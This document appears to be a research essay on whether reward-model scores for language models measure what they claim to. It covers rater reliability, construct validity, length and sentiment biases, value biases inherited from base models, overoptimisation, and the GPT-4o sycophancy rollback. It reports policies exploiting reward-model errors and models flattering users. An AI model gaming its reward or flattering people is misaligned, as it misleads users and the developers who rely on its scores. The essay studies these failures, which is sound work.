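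A few additions would make the results easier to interpret. The team could keep the two answers in their original positions for half the repeats and swap them for the other half. If raters contradict themselves much more often after a swap, position is affecting their choices. The team could also include some pairs with an obvious winner to estimate how often raters are careless, since an attentive rater should rarely change her mind about those. Finally, it could place some repeats early in a shift and others after a long run of distressing material, as a first test of whether a rater's state affects her answers.

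If a rater changes her choice only when two answers are nearly equal in quality, the developer can keep both labels and train the reward model towards a small score gap. If she changes her choice on pairs where one answer is clearly better, her labels deserve less weight. An "unsure" button would let her report that she has no preference, so the developer wouldn't have to infer it from contradictory answers.

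## Does the score measure the quality it is named after?

If a rater always picks the longer answer, a reward model can predict her choices well by measuring only length. Researchers need evidence beyond her labels to test the construct validity of the model's "helpfulness" score and discover that it measures length.

The idea of construct validity comes from psychology. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before they publish a psychological test. The committee distinguished four kinds of validity, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained one of them. For predictive and concurrent validity, the researcher measures an outcome of interest separately for the same people and calculates its correlation with the test. Content validity concerns how well the test covers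 its subject. Construct validity matters for qualities that no single outcome defines.

Helpfulness is one of those. If the silent friend writes back, that doesn't prove that the practical answer was more helpful than the warm one, since the friend may have had other reasons. Researchers therefore have to combine several partial tests, which Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies to AI evaluation:

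- *Content coverage* is how much of the quality the test items sample. PPE's human votes, for example, hardly cover harm.
- *Convergent validity* is how closely the score follows other measures of the same quality.
- *Discriminant validity* is how well the score stays apart from measures of different qualities.

Benchmarks can leave large gaps in coverage. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the European Union's list of AI capabilities that matter for regulation. Nearly 62 per cent of the relevant coverage was about a model's tendency to make things up, and no question was about evading human oversight.

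### A worked example with two qualities

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a way to test convergence and separation together in 1959. As Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains, the researcher measures two or more qualities by two or more methods and sets out all the correlations. Suppose a human panel rates several hundred answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and a reward model gives each answer a score for both. The table shows invented results for two such models:

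| Correlation between | Should be | Model that separates the qualities | Model that blurs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's helpfulness and model's helpfulness | High | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Panel's harmlessness and model's harmlessness | High | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Panel's helpfulness and model's harmlessness | Low | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Panel's harmlessness and model's helpfulness | Low | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Model's helpfulness and model's harmlessness | Close to the panel's figure | 0.25 | 0.90 |
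| Panel's helpfulness and panel's harmlessness | The figure to compare with | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The blurring model's two scores both measure something closer to general polish, though a developer who checked only the first two rows would think the models equally good. If the developer gave the blurring model's harmlessness score more weight in training, the policy would mostly become more polished.

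The panel's own correlation of 0.20 between helpfulness and harmlessness is a better standard for a "low" correlation than zero, provided the panel can tell the two qualities apart. Careful answers may tend to be both helpful and harmless, and a rater who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. The full matrix also lists each measure's reliability, which limits how high the correlations can be.

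Campbell and Fiske counted agreement as evidence of validity only when it came from independent methods. A reward model trained on a panel's labels is not independent of that panel. If the panel favours long answers, the model will probably favour them too, and the two will agree partly for that reason. As Caban points out, when a signal is distorted, agreeing on it means agreeing on the distortion. A more independent check would be to ask users a month later whether they had followed the advice and were glad they had. The field experiment on X feeds was an independent check of this kind.

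### The question the raters answered

The wording of the question that raters answer partly determines what their labels measure. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to give medical advice, and one answer repeats the dose printed on a packet of painkillers. Raters asked "Does this text state a dose?" will say yes, but raters asked "Does this text break the rule against medical advice?" may well say no, because they consider what the rule is meant to prevent.

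Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on labels about facts differ from models trained on labels about rule violations. In the painkiller example, a developer who collected factual labels to save money and applied the rule afterwards by formula would get a model that flags the packet dose, although the people who were shown the rule would have let it pass. This could happen even if both groups of raters were perfectly reliable, so before collecting any labels, the developer has to decide which judgement the score should represent.

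Harm ratings have the same problem. A rater in PluriHarms could rate a question about a reactor's safety systems as very harmful and still want a chatbot to explain the general principles, so a model trained on harm ratings might not predict when people want a refusal.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that developers usually ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse, and that people don't treat these as opposite questions. Given a dream destination with many attractions and many drawbacks, and a plain local trip with few of either, people tend to pick the dream destination both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Christian and colleagues worry that if asking which answer is better directs raters' attention to strengths, a reward model trained on their choices may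 distinguish finely among good answers but only crudely among bad ones, where safety matters most.

Christian and colleagues found a pattern like this in ten reward models that scored one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In eight of them, scores changed more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When the prompt asked for the worst thing instead, the steeper slope moved to the negative words in five of the ten. But this experiment changed only the question in the prompt, not the question put to raters. To test the worry directly, a team could have raters judge the same pairs under both wordings of their question and train a reward model on each set of labels.

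### Length, polish and tone

Length is the best-known unwanted influence on these scores. Christian and colleagues cite work in which reward models still favoured length after developers had balanced the training data. A *partial correlation* estimates how well a model agrees with a panel once length is held constant:

partial correlation = (r_MP − r_ML × r_PL) / √((1 − r_ML²) × (1 − r_PL²))

Here r_MP is the correlation between model and panel, r_ML between model and length, and r_PL between panel and length. If r_MP = 0.50, r_ML = 0.60 and r_PL = 0.50, the partial correlation is only 0.29.

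That figure may understate how well the score measures quality. People may prefer longer answers because they are often more complete, but the formula removes this legitimate overlap between length and quality along with the effect of padding. An experiment can do better by changing one feature while keeping the meaning the same.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used both approaches on an open reward model. They used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 preference data and two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained on three other datasets, and the later one on those plus Anthropic's data. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the *target* features, which the training was supposed to reward. The other 17 were *spoiler* features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which the model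 might pick up by accident.

Their first metric, *feature imprint*, comes from a regression:

score = baseline for the prompt + sum of the imprints of the features present + error

A feature's imprint is how many points it adds to the score when the prompt and the other marked features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on Anthropic's data therefore moved the score towards the intended quality, which is good evidence of convergence. The evidence of separation is weaker, because eloquence still made up for about two-fifths of the points a text lost by being harmful.

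*Alignment resistance* is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater rejected. It fell from 43 per cent in the earlier model to 26 per cent in the later one. (In the abstract, the 26 per cent refers to pairs on which AI labellers disagreed with the raters, but the counts in the body cover all pairs.) Despite this improvement, training also turned 8 per cent of pairs from right to wrong.

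"Resistance" is probably too strong a word for this. Raters disagree so often on Anthropic's pairs that even a perfect model would match only 63 to 75.5 per cent of fresh labels. The later model matched 74 per cent, so its own errors may account for little of the remaining disagreement. However, it had seen these pairs in training, which would tend to raise its score. GPT-4 Turbo's labels fit this reading. When it had a preference, it agreed with the rater on 86 per cent of the pairs where both reward models matched the rater's label, but on only 34 per cent of those where neither did.

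Revel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'. The raters may have made mistakes where they disagreed with the models. But both systems are language models and may have learned the same habits from similar text, so their agreement doesn't show who was right. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness on 73 per cent of pairs. The features in the regression are also GPT-4 Turbo's judgements, and some of those labels changed when Revel and colleagues used a different model to supply them.

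For their third metric, *alignment robustness*, the team had a language model rewrite a random 1 per cent of the pairs in a different tone, and kept only rewrites that left the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness unchanged. The change in tone had a clear but small effect on the reward model's score. Its agreement with the raters fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Among the features tested, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13 per cent when the chosen answer became less positive, and by 12 per cent when the rejected answer became more positive. If the chance of a switch had been 10 per cent, a 13 per cent rise in the odds would make it about 11 per cent.

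These results come from one model with 435 million parameters, far smaller than the reward models that lead recent benchmarks. The method would work on newer ones too. A developer could set a limit in advance on the imprint of eloquence and test each new reward model against it.

### When one model reports several qualities

Some reward models report several named scores. ArmoRM, from 2024, gives each answer 19 scores, including helpfulness, safety, honesty and verbosity. A second network weights the scores according to the prompt and combines them into one reward. The names are useful only if, for example, the "safety" score tracks safety rather than a general impression of quality.

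Only one study, posted on a forum, has audited the 19 scores, and other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on its figures. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's data, only the readability score passed the author's test, with 71 per cent accuracy. The helpfulness score was 43 per cent accurate and the safety score 52 per cent. On two datasets with more clearly structured pairs, 17 scores passed on one and 18 on the other.

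The author reports that only one score beat chance on Anthropic's data, but the pass mark was 65 per cent, and chance is 50. The truthfulness score got 60 per cent of 800 pairs right, which is well above chance. A perfect model might match only 63 per cent of the labels in this data, so a pass mark of 65 could be out of reach. The pairs also mixed two tasks. In some pairs, raters had chosen the less harmful answer, which is often a refusal, so a sound helpfulness score could easily pick the other answer.

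Predicting what people like is also an odd test of a verbosity score. The audit's better test used NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, in which people had rated each answer on five separate qualities. It compared pairs of answers that differed clearly on one quality and only slightly on the other four. The wordier answer got the higher verbosity score 95 per cent of the time, although the score had matched only 39 per cent of the choices in Anthropic's data. The complexity score reached 86 per cent, but on just 35 pairs.

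ArmoRM did worse at separating the qualities. Across the answers in Anthropic's data, its helpfulness and correctness scores correlated at 0.94, and its safety and honesty scores at 0.86. On 200 pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the safety score was right 71 per cent of the time and the helpfulness score 67 per cent. That gap could be chance, but a helpfulness score should be clearly more accurate on such pairs. ArmoRM therefore looks more like the blurring model in the invented table than its 19 labels suggest. To confirm this, the audit would have to compare those correlations with the correlations among human ratings of the same answers. Correct answers are usually more helpful, so people's ratings of the two qualities may be almost as strongly correlated.

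A safety score based on refusals would be a poor measure of *sycophancy*, which is pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. An AI judge, itself a Gemini model, rated 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 on sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. A pass-or-fail verdict based on refusal explained only 29 per cent of the variance in the judge's sycophancy scores. This is because prompts that demand praise for the user's intellect ask for nothing harmful, so there is nothing to refuse, yet they drew the most sycophantic responses, with an average of 3.27 when the system had no special instructions. Requests for help with unethical acts averaged 1.72.

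The judge also tended to rate more sycophantic responses as less truthful, with a rank correlation of 0.40, which is low enough to suggest that the two qualities are related but distinct. However, all these correlations come from one judge following one set of written instructions, which included treating the qualities as separate. Scores from DeepSeek V3, an outside model, had correlations of between 0.30 and 0.70 with the Gemini judge's scores, so the two models did not always rank the responses alike.

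A human panel could help settle whether people see two qualities or one, but Keough's was very small. Five people gave 236 ratings of 73 responses. The five included Keough and three relatives, which Keough discloses and treats as a serious limitation. The responses were also those on which the judge's votes had varied most. With 73 items, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about 0.08 to 0.50. If such a panel's ratings of flattery and falsehood rose and fell together while the judge's did not, the panel might have missed a real distinction, or the judge might have imposed one that matters little to people. A larger panel would have to rate some responses that flatter while stating only true things, and others that state falsehoods without flattery.

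### Values that did not come from the raters

Training on raters' comparisons adjusts a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Some of the model's earlier tendencies may remain and affect the score, even if no rater endorsed them.

To look for such tendencies, Christian and colleagues had each of the ten reward models score every *token* in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, instead of choosing test answers by hand. Tokens are the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text. Meta's open Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's open Gemma models have one of 256,000. One Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", along with "wonder" and "hope". A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest.

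More troubling, some of the lowest scores went to words for minority groups, including "blacks" and "homosexuals", which appeared among slurs and words for violent crime in one model and among broken computer code in the other. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appeared mostly in answers that raters had rejected as unsafe, so the models learned to mark down the words themselves. Poor documentation of the training data makes this hard to confirm. If they are right, a score that developers read as a measure of how good people think an answer is partly measures how much it resembles rejected answers.

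Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for positive words being more common, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and in eight for the "worst" question. A word's frequency has no obvious bearing on whether it is a good answer. Christian and colleagues think the effect may come from the original language models, which learned to predict common words.

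The outside comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two entries from Wikipedia and choose which one they rank higher. The data contain 1.8 million choices by 12,515 people about more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The reward models scored each of these entries as an answer to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

The average Kendall correlation between a reward model's ranking and the visitors' was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, 0.29 means that the two rankings put about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order. Two reward models correlated with each other at 0.55 on average, or about 78 per cent of pairs. The models therefore had something in common that they did not share with the visitors. Some of the largest differences were:

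| Entry | Visitors' rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | About 200 | 6,591 |

The visitors' rankings are weak evidence about the values of people in general. The visitors volunteered and probably don't represent any wider population, and they saw pictures that the models did not. The two questions also differ, so someone may rank "Universe" first because it contains everything else, while a reward model scores "unconditional love" highly because it suits a question about greatness. The models' low ranking of "Black people" is harder to explain by wording, because both questions asked for a judgement of worth and the visitors placed that entry thousands of positions higher.

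### How the starting model shapes the score

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the difference between "love" and "freedom" using a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated to measure two broad kinds of concern in language. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, while *communion* words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to others. The ten reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

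When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect values and the models don't just score certain words highly whatever the prompt. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the favoured side would beat one from the other side about 61 per cent of the time.

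The two groups of models overlap a good deal but differ in relative emphasis. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Llama-based models included 2.33 agency words and 3.67 communion words. The top ten of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Both families scored love and friendship highly, but only the Llama-based models ranked freedom and opportunity alongside them.

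The difference was there before any reward training. The team compared how likely the original language models were to produce each word, using this score:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The difference between their logarithms measures the relative difference, and multiplying by the average of p and q keeps very rare words from dominating. If "freedom" has a probability of 5 per cent under Gemma and 40 per cent under Llama, the score is 0.225 × 2.08, or 0.47. A word with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in 10,000 under Llama has a much larger relative difference, but its score is only about 0.0006.

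When the researchers compared small versions of Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters.

The reward models in the first comparison had different developers and training data, so the team then trained its own. It started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and gave both the same comparisons in the same way. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but the quantity did:

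- With between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap. The researchers estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 or more to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma.
- Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did. Their gap with the Llama-based models remained at the largest amount of data.
- Two existing reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had trained them with a method that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

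A team could choose its raters carefully, measure their reliability and train on 40,000 comparisons, as many as HelpSteer3 has, and still get a score that depends partly on which company's language model the team started from. Ordinary accuracy might not reveal this dependence, because few test pairs require a choice between independence and closeness. A team can check for it by training two reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different base model, and inspecting the pairs they rank differently.

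### What a one-word answer can reveal

Testing with one-word answers reduces the usual confounds, because the answers hardly vary in length, structure or factual accuracy. Researchers can also score every possible answer instead of relying on the few examples they thought to try.

But reward models learn mostly from comparisons of full replies to users' questions, so a single word is an unusual input. Scores for broken code and odd fragments may be a poor guide to how the model scores ordinary prose. "Love" and "freedom" are also both excellent answers to a question with no right answer. A reward model might rank them by a slight preference left over from its original training, which would hardly matter if one answer contained better advice.

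Christian and colleagues offer some evidence that the pattern extends to longer text. Their 2025 study used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string to raise or lower its score. The search found strings with similar themes, such as love and beauty, but they were often ungrammatical and full of stray symbols. The team names only one reward model for these searches, a small one based on Gemma, so the searches can't show whether Llama's and Gemma's preferences also differ in longer answers. In 2026, the team argued that the biases would carry over to policies trained with these models, but the experiments measured scores and did not include training a policy.

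A more direct test would use pairs of complete answers. For the question about the silent friend, one answer could focus on repairing the friendship and the other on building a fuller life without it. Both would need to be equally long, well written and practical, which a human panel could confirm. Researchers would write a few hundred such pairs on different subjects and score them with reward models trained on the same comparisons from different base models. Raw scores from two models aren't on the same scale, so the researchers would convert the score gap for each pair into a Bradley-Terry probability. If the Gemma-based model gave the answer about repairing the friendship an average 60 per cent chance of winning and the Llama-based model gave it 45 per cent, the choice of base model would be affecting which advice gets rewarded. If both gave it about the same chance, the difference between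 "love" and "freedom" would matter much less to anyone asking for advice.

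## Does agreement with raters survive when a system is trained to maximise the score?

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers that already exist. Training pushes a policy towards whichever answers the reward model scores highest, including kinds of answer that no rater has seen. A reward model that agrees well with raters on ordinary answers can be badly wrong about these unfamiliar ones, and the policy can then raise its score by writing worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this *overoptimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

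### Why the top score is usually too high

The simplest way to optimise a score is *best-of-N selection*. The policy generates N answers to the same question, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Suppose that each score is the answer's true value plus an independent error, and that the true value and the error are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the policy writes 100 answers, the highest score will be about 3.5 on average, but the true value of that answer will average only about 1.8. Both a high true value and a positive error raise the score, so the top-scoring answer is usually both good and overrated. The answer with the highest true value would average about 2.5 in true value.

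Gao and colleagues give the general rule for errors of this kind. When both averages are zero:

expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

When the true value and the error have equal variances, half of a high score is error on average. More selection still helps, because the true value rises half as fast as the score.

That stops being true if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that most are small but a few are enormous. Imagine a reward model that scores 99 answers in 100 exactly right. The remaining one contains some phrase that adds a random bonus of between 10 and 1,000 points, whatever the answer's quality. The table shows the average true value of the winning answer for both models:

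| Number of answers to choose from | Bell-curve errors | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 answers, at least one almost certainly contains the phrase, so the highest-scoring answer is no better than one picked at random. Yet the second model would do far better on a benchmark, ordering about 99 per cent of random pairs correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the first.

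Even when errors follow a bell curve, the score is less informative near the top. The first model's scores correlate with true value at 0.71 across all answers, 0.38 among the top tenth by score, and 0.30 among the top hundredth. The correlation falls because the top answers have similar scores, while their errors vary almost as much as they do across all answers. For the second model, the correlation among the top hundredth is practically zero. A policy late in training depends on agreement at the top, but a benchmark of ordinary answers mostly measures agreement across the whole range.

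### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's score.

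They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the original policy and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-N selection it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for 100 answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N selection: gain = d × (α − β × d)

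reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the errors outweigh the gains. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-N selection would reach its largest gain, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain would be zero. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-N formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then checked it on up to 60,000.

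Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. Many developers add a penalty for moving far from the original policy. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not make the policy any better at a given distance from the original. The team warned that this might depend on the settings.

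Under the bell-curve rule above, the gold score should always rise with the small model's score. It eventually fell, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or a different process was also at work. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

The study's main weakness is that its gold standard is a model rather than human raters. The curves show how a small model's scores diverge from those of a larger one built in the same way and trained on human labels. If both models overrated confident prose, the gold score could keep rising while people's opinion of the answers fell. The gold model also labelled pairs with perfect consistency, which human raters never do.

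*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's verdicts, so this later work also lacks human judges. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

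Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is below log M, further optimisation can improve the policy. Once K passes log M, the comparisons do not contain enough information to support further gains, and the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. A developer should therefore increase K only as log M grows. This requires far more data for each further gain, because going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M and raises the achievable gain by about 41 per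 cent.

The result includes a proof that no method of fitting the reward model can beat the limit, assuming that true values follow a bell curve. Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. The gold standard was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

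A developer choosing between reward models needs to know whether benchmark scores predict how people will judge the policies trained with them. The most direct test is to train a policy with each reward model and ask people which policy they prefer. Frick and colleagues did this in September 2024 for nine reward models. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama to prefer the answers that the reward model scored highest over other answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained policies, without knowing which was which.

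The best policy would beat the original Llama about 55 per cent of the time. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error, so training with those reward models produced no improvement that users could see. One of the four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as users did but was poor at predicting individual votes. Across the nine, accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of the trained policy's rating, with a correlation of 0.77, while agreement on the ranking of chatbots predicted almost nothing. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

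A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome of training slightly better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so it is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The measure that produced it was also the best of many that the team tried. Both the test votes and the final votes came from Chatbot Arena, so if its visitors like a certain style, a reward model that favours that style will do well on both. The correlation fell a little when the team adjusted the final ratings for style. DPO is also a mild test, as Frick and colleagues acknowledge, because the policy learned from a fixed set of answers and had little chance to find new ones that exploit the reward model.

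Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 against two uses of a reward model. For best-of-16 selection, they used 113 reward models to choose answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. Reward models that suited the policy all raised that average to roughly 60, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, so a better benchmark score made little difference above a modest threshold.

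The model that a reward model was built from mattered more. The policy was Tulu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI had built from Meta's base Llama 3.1 model. Training it with reward models built from Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 worked much less well, even though some of them had the highest benchmark scores. Tulu and the chat version differ only in the training that followed the base model. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own starting model. No human judges compared the trained policies, so these results concern skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, not user preferences.

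### Why accuracy isn't enough

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the spread of scores matters too. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average, and less likely if it scores below. Suppose the policy often writes four answers, and two reward models score them like this:

| | Worst answer | Second worst | Second best | Best answer |
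|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Second reward model | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose one reward model orders all six possible pairs of answers correctly, and a second gets one pair wrong. If the first model's scores are so close together that each training step hardly changes the policy, the less accurate model will improve the policy faster. The spread of scores also depends on the policy, since a reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly and give another policy's answers nearly equal scores. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy. The proof covers only the speed of improvement, so the more accurate reward model might still produce the better policy if the developer could train for long enough.

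Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward model errors can help training. Suppose a policy usually answers the question about the silent friend with warm sympathy and no advice, and only rarely gives the better, practical advice. If the sympathetic answer scores 0.8 and the practical one scores 1, training may at first strengthen the sympathetic answer because it comes up so often, and the policy may then keep giving it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the sympathetic answer a very low score would move the policy to the practical answer sooner. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes make little difference, but accuracy counts all these errors equally.

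Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results markedly less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. They also tried a measure that doesn't penalise a wrong ranking if the worse answers still score below the policy's average, since training will probably not reinforce those answers. This usually predicted the results better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. The tests took "true" quality from ArmoRM, whose 19 scores seem to separate qualities poorly. Trends were similar with a different reward model as the standard and with a GPT model as the judge, so ArmoRM's quirks probably don't fully explain the findings.

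A reward model may also pick the right answer for a bad reason. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied this in generative reward models, whose written reasoning can be checked. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but gives the sympathetic reply's bulleted list as its reason. A policy trained on such choices could learn to write lists.

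Lai and colleagues trained the same policy separately with two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed while its reward kept rising. On HelpSteer3, the reasons for RRM-32B's correct choices failed to match reference explanations 59 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

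The team then counted a judgement as correct only if both the choice and the reason were right. On HelpSteer3 this measure correlated at 0.95 with the trained policies' average benchmark results, while ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.37. The gap was as large on the other two benchmarks.

These correlations appear to rest on only seven policies, and the one that collapsed has a large effect. Recalculating from the paper's average results for the other six gives a correlation on HelpSteer3 of 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the measure that checks reasons. This result is much less dramatic, although developers would want to predict a collapse, and RRM-32B did have the worst score for reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues checked some of these decisions against human annotators, but the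 measure could still partly reflect how closely a reward model's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

Four of these studies give a correlation between accuracy and results:

| Study | Kind of optimisation | Reward models | What measured the results | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 113 | Benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO on fixed answers | 9 | Human votes | 0.77 |
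| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13 | Another reward model | Below 0.4 |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 7 | Benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Accuracy predicted the results well when the optimisation was mild and poorly when the policy could search freely for high scores. We would expect this from the argument about selection, but the studies also differ in other ways. For example, Malik and colleagues included some very weak reward models, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Only Frick and colleagues asked people to judge the trained policies, and they used one of the milder optimisation methods. The evidence on full reinforcement learning therefore comes entirely from benchmarks and from models used in place of human raters.

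### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

These problems can get past a company's checks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

According to the OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

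Adding a useful signal to the reward could push a policy towards flattery if the signal gets too much weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward model gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main model has 80 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.66. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, so training pushes the policy towards flattery even though neither signal has become less accurate.

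The update had been through several checks:

- *Offline evaluations*, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- *A/B tests*, which gave the new version to a small number of users, suggested that they liked it.
- *Safety checks* looked mostly for malicious use and for poor handling of high-stakes subjects such as suicide, according to *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account.
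- *Expert testers* talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some felt that it was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, which adds that they had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI launched the update because the A/B results were positive. But those tests measured much the same thing as the new reward signal: users' immediate reactions. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, they will probably also like a flattering model in a short trial. The testers were a more independent check, but the company gave their doubts less weight than the A/B results.

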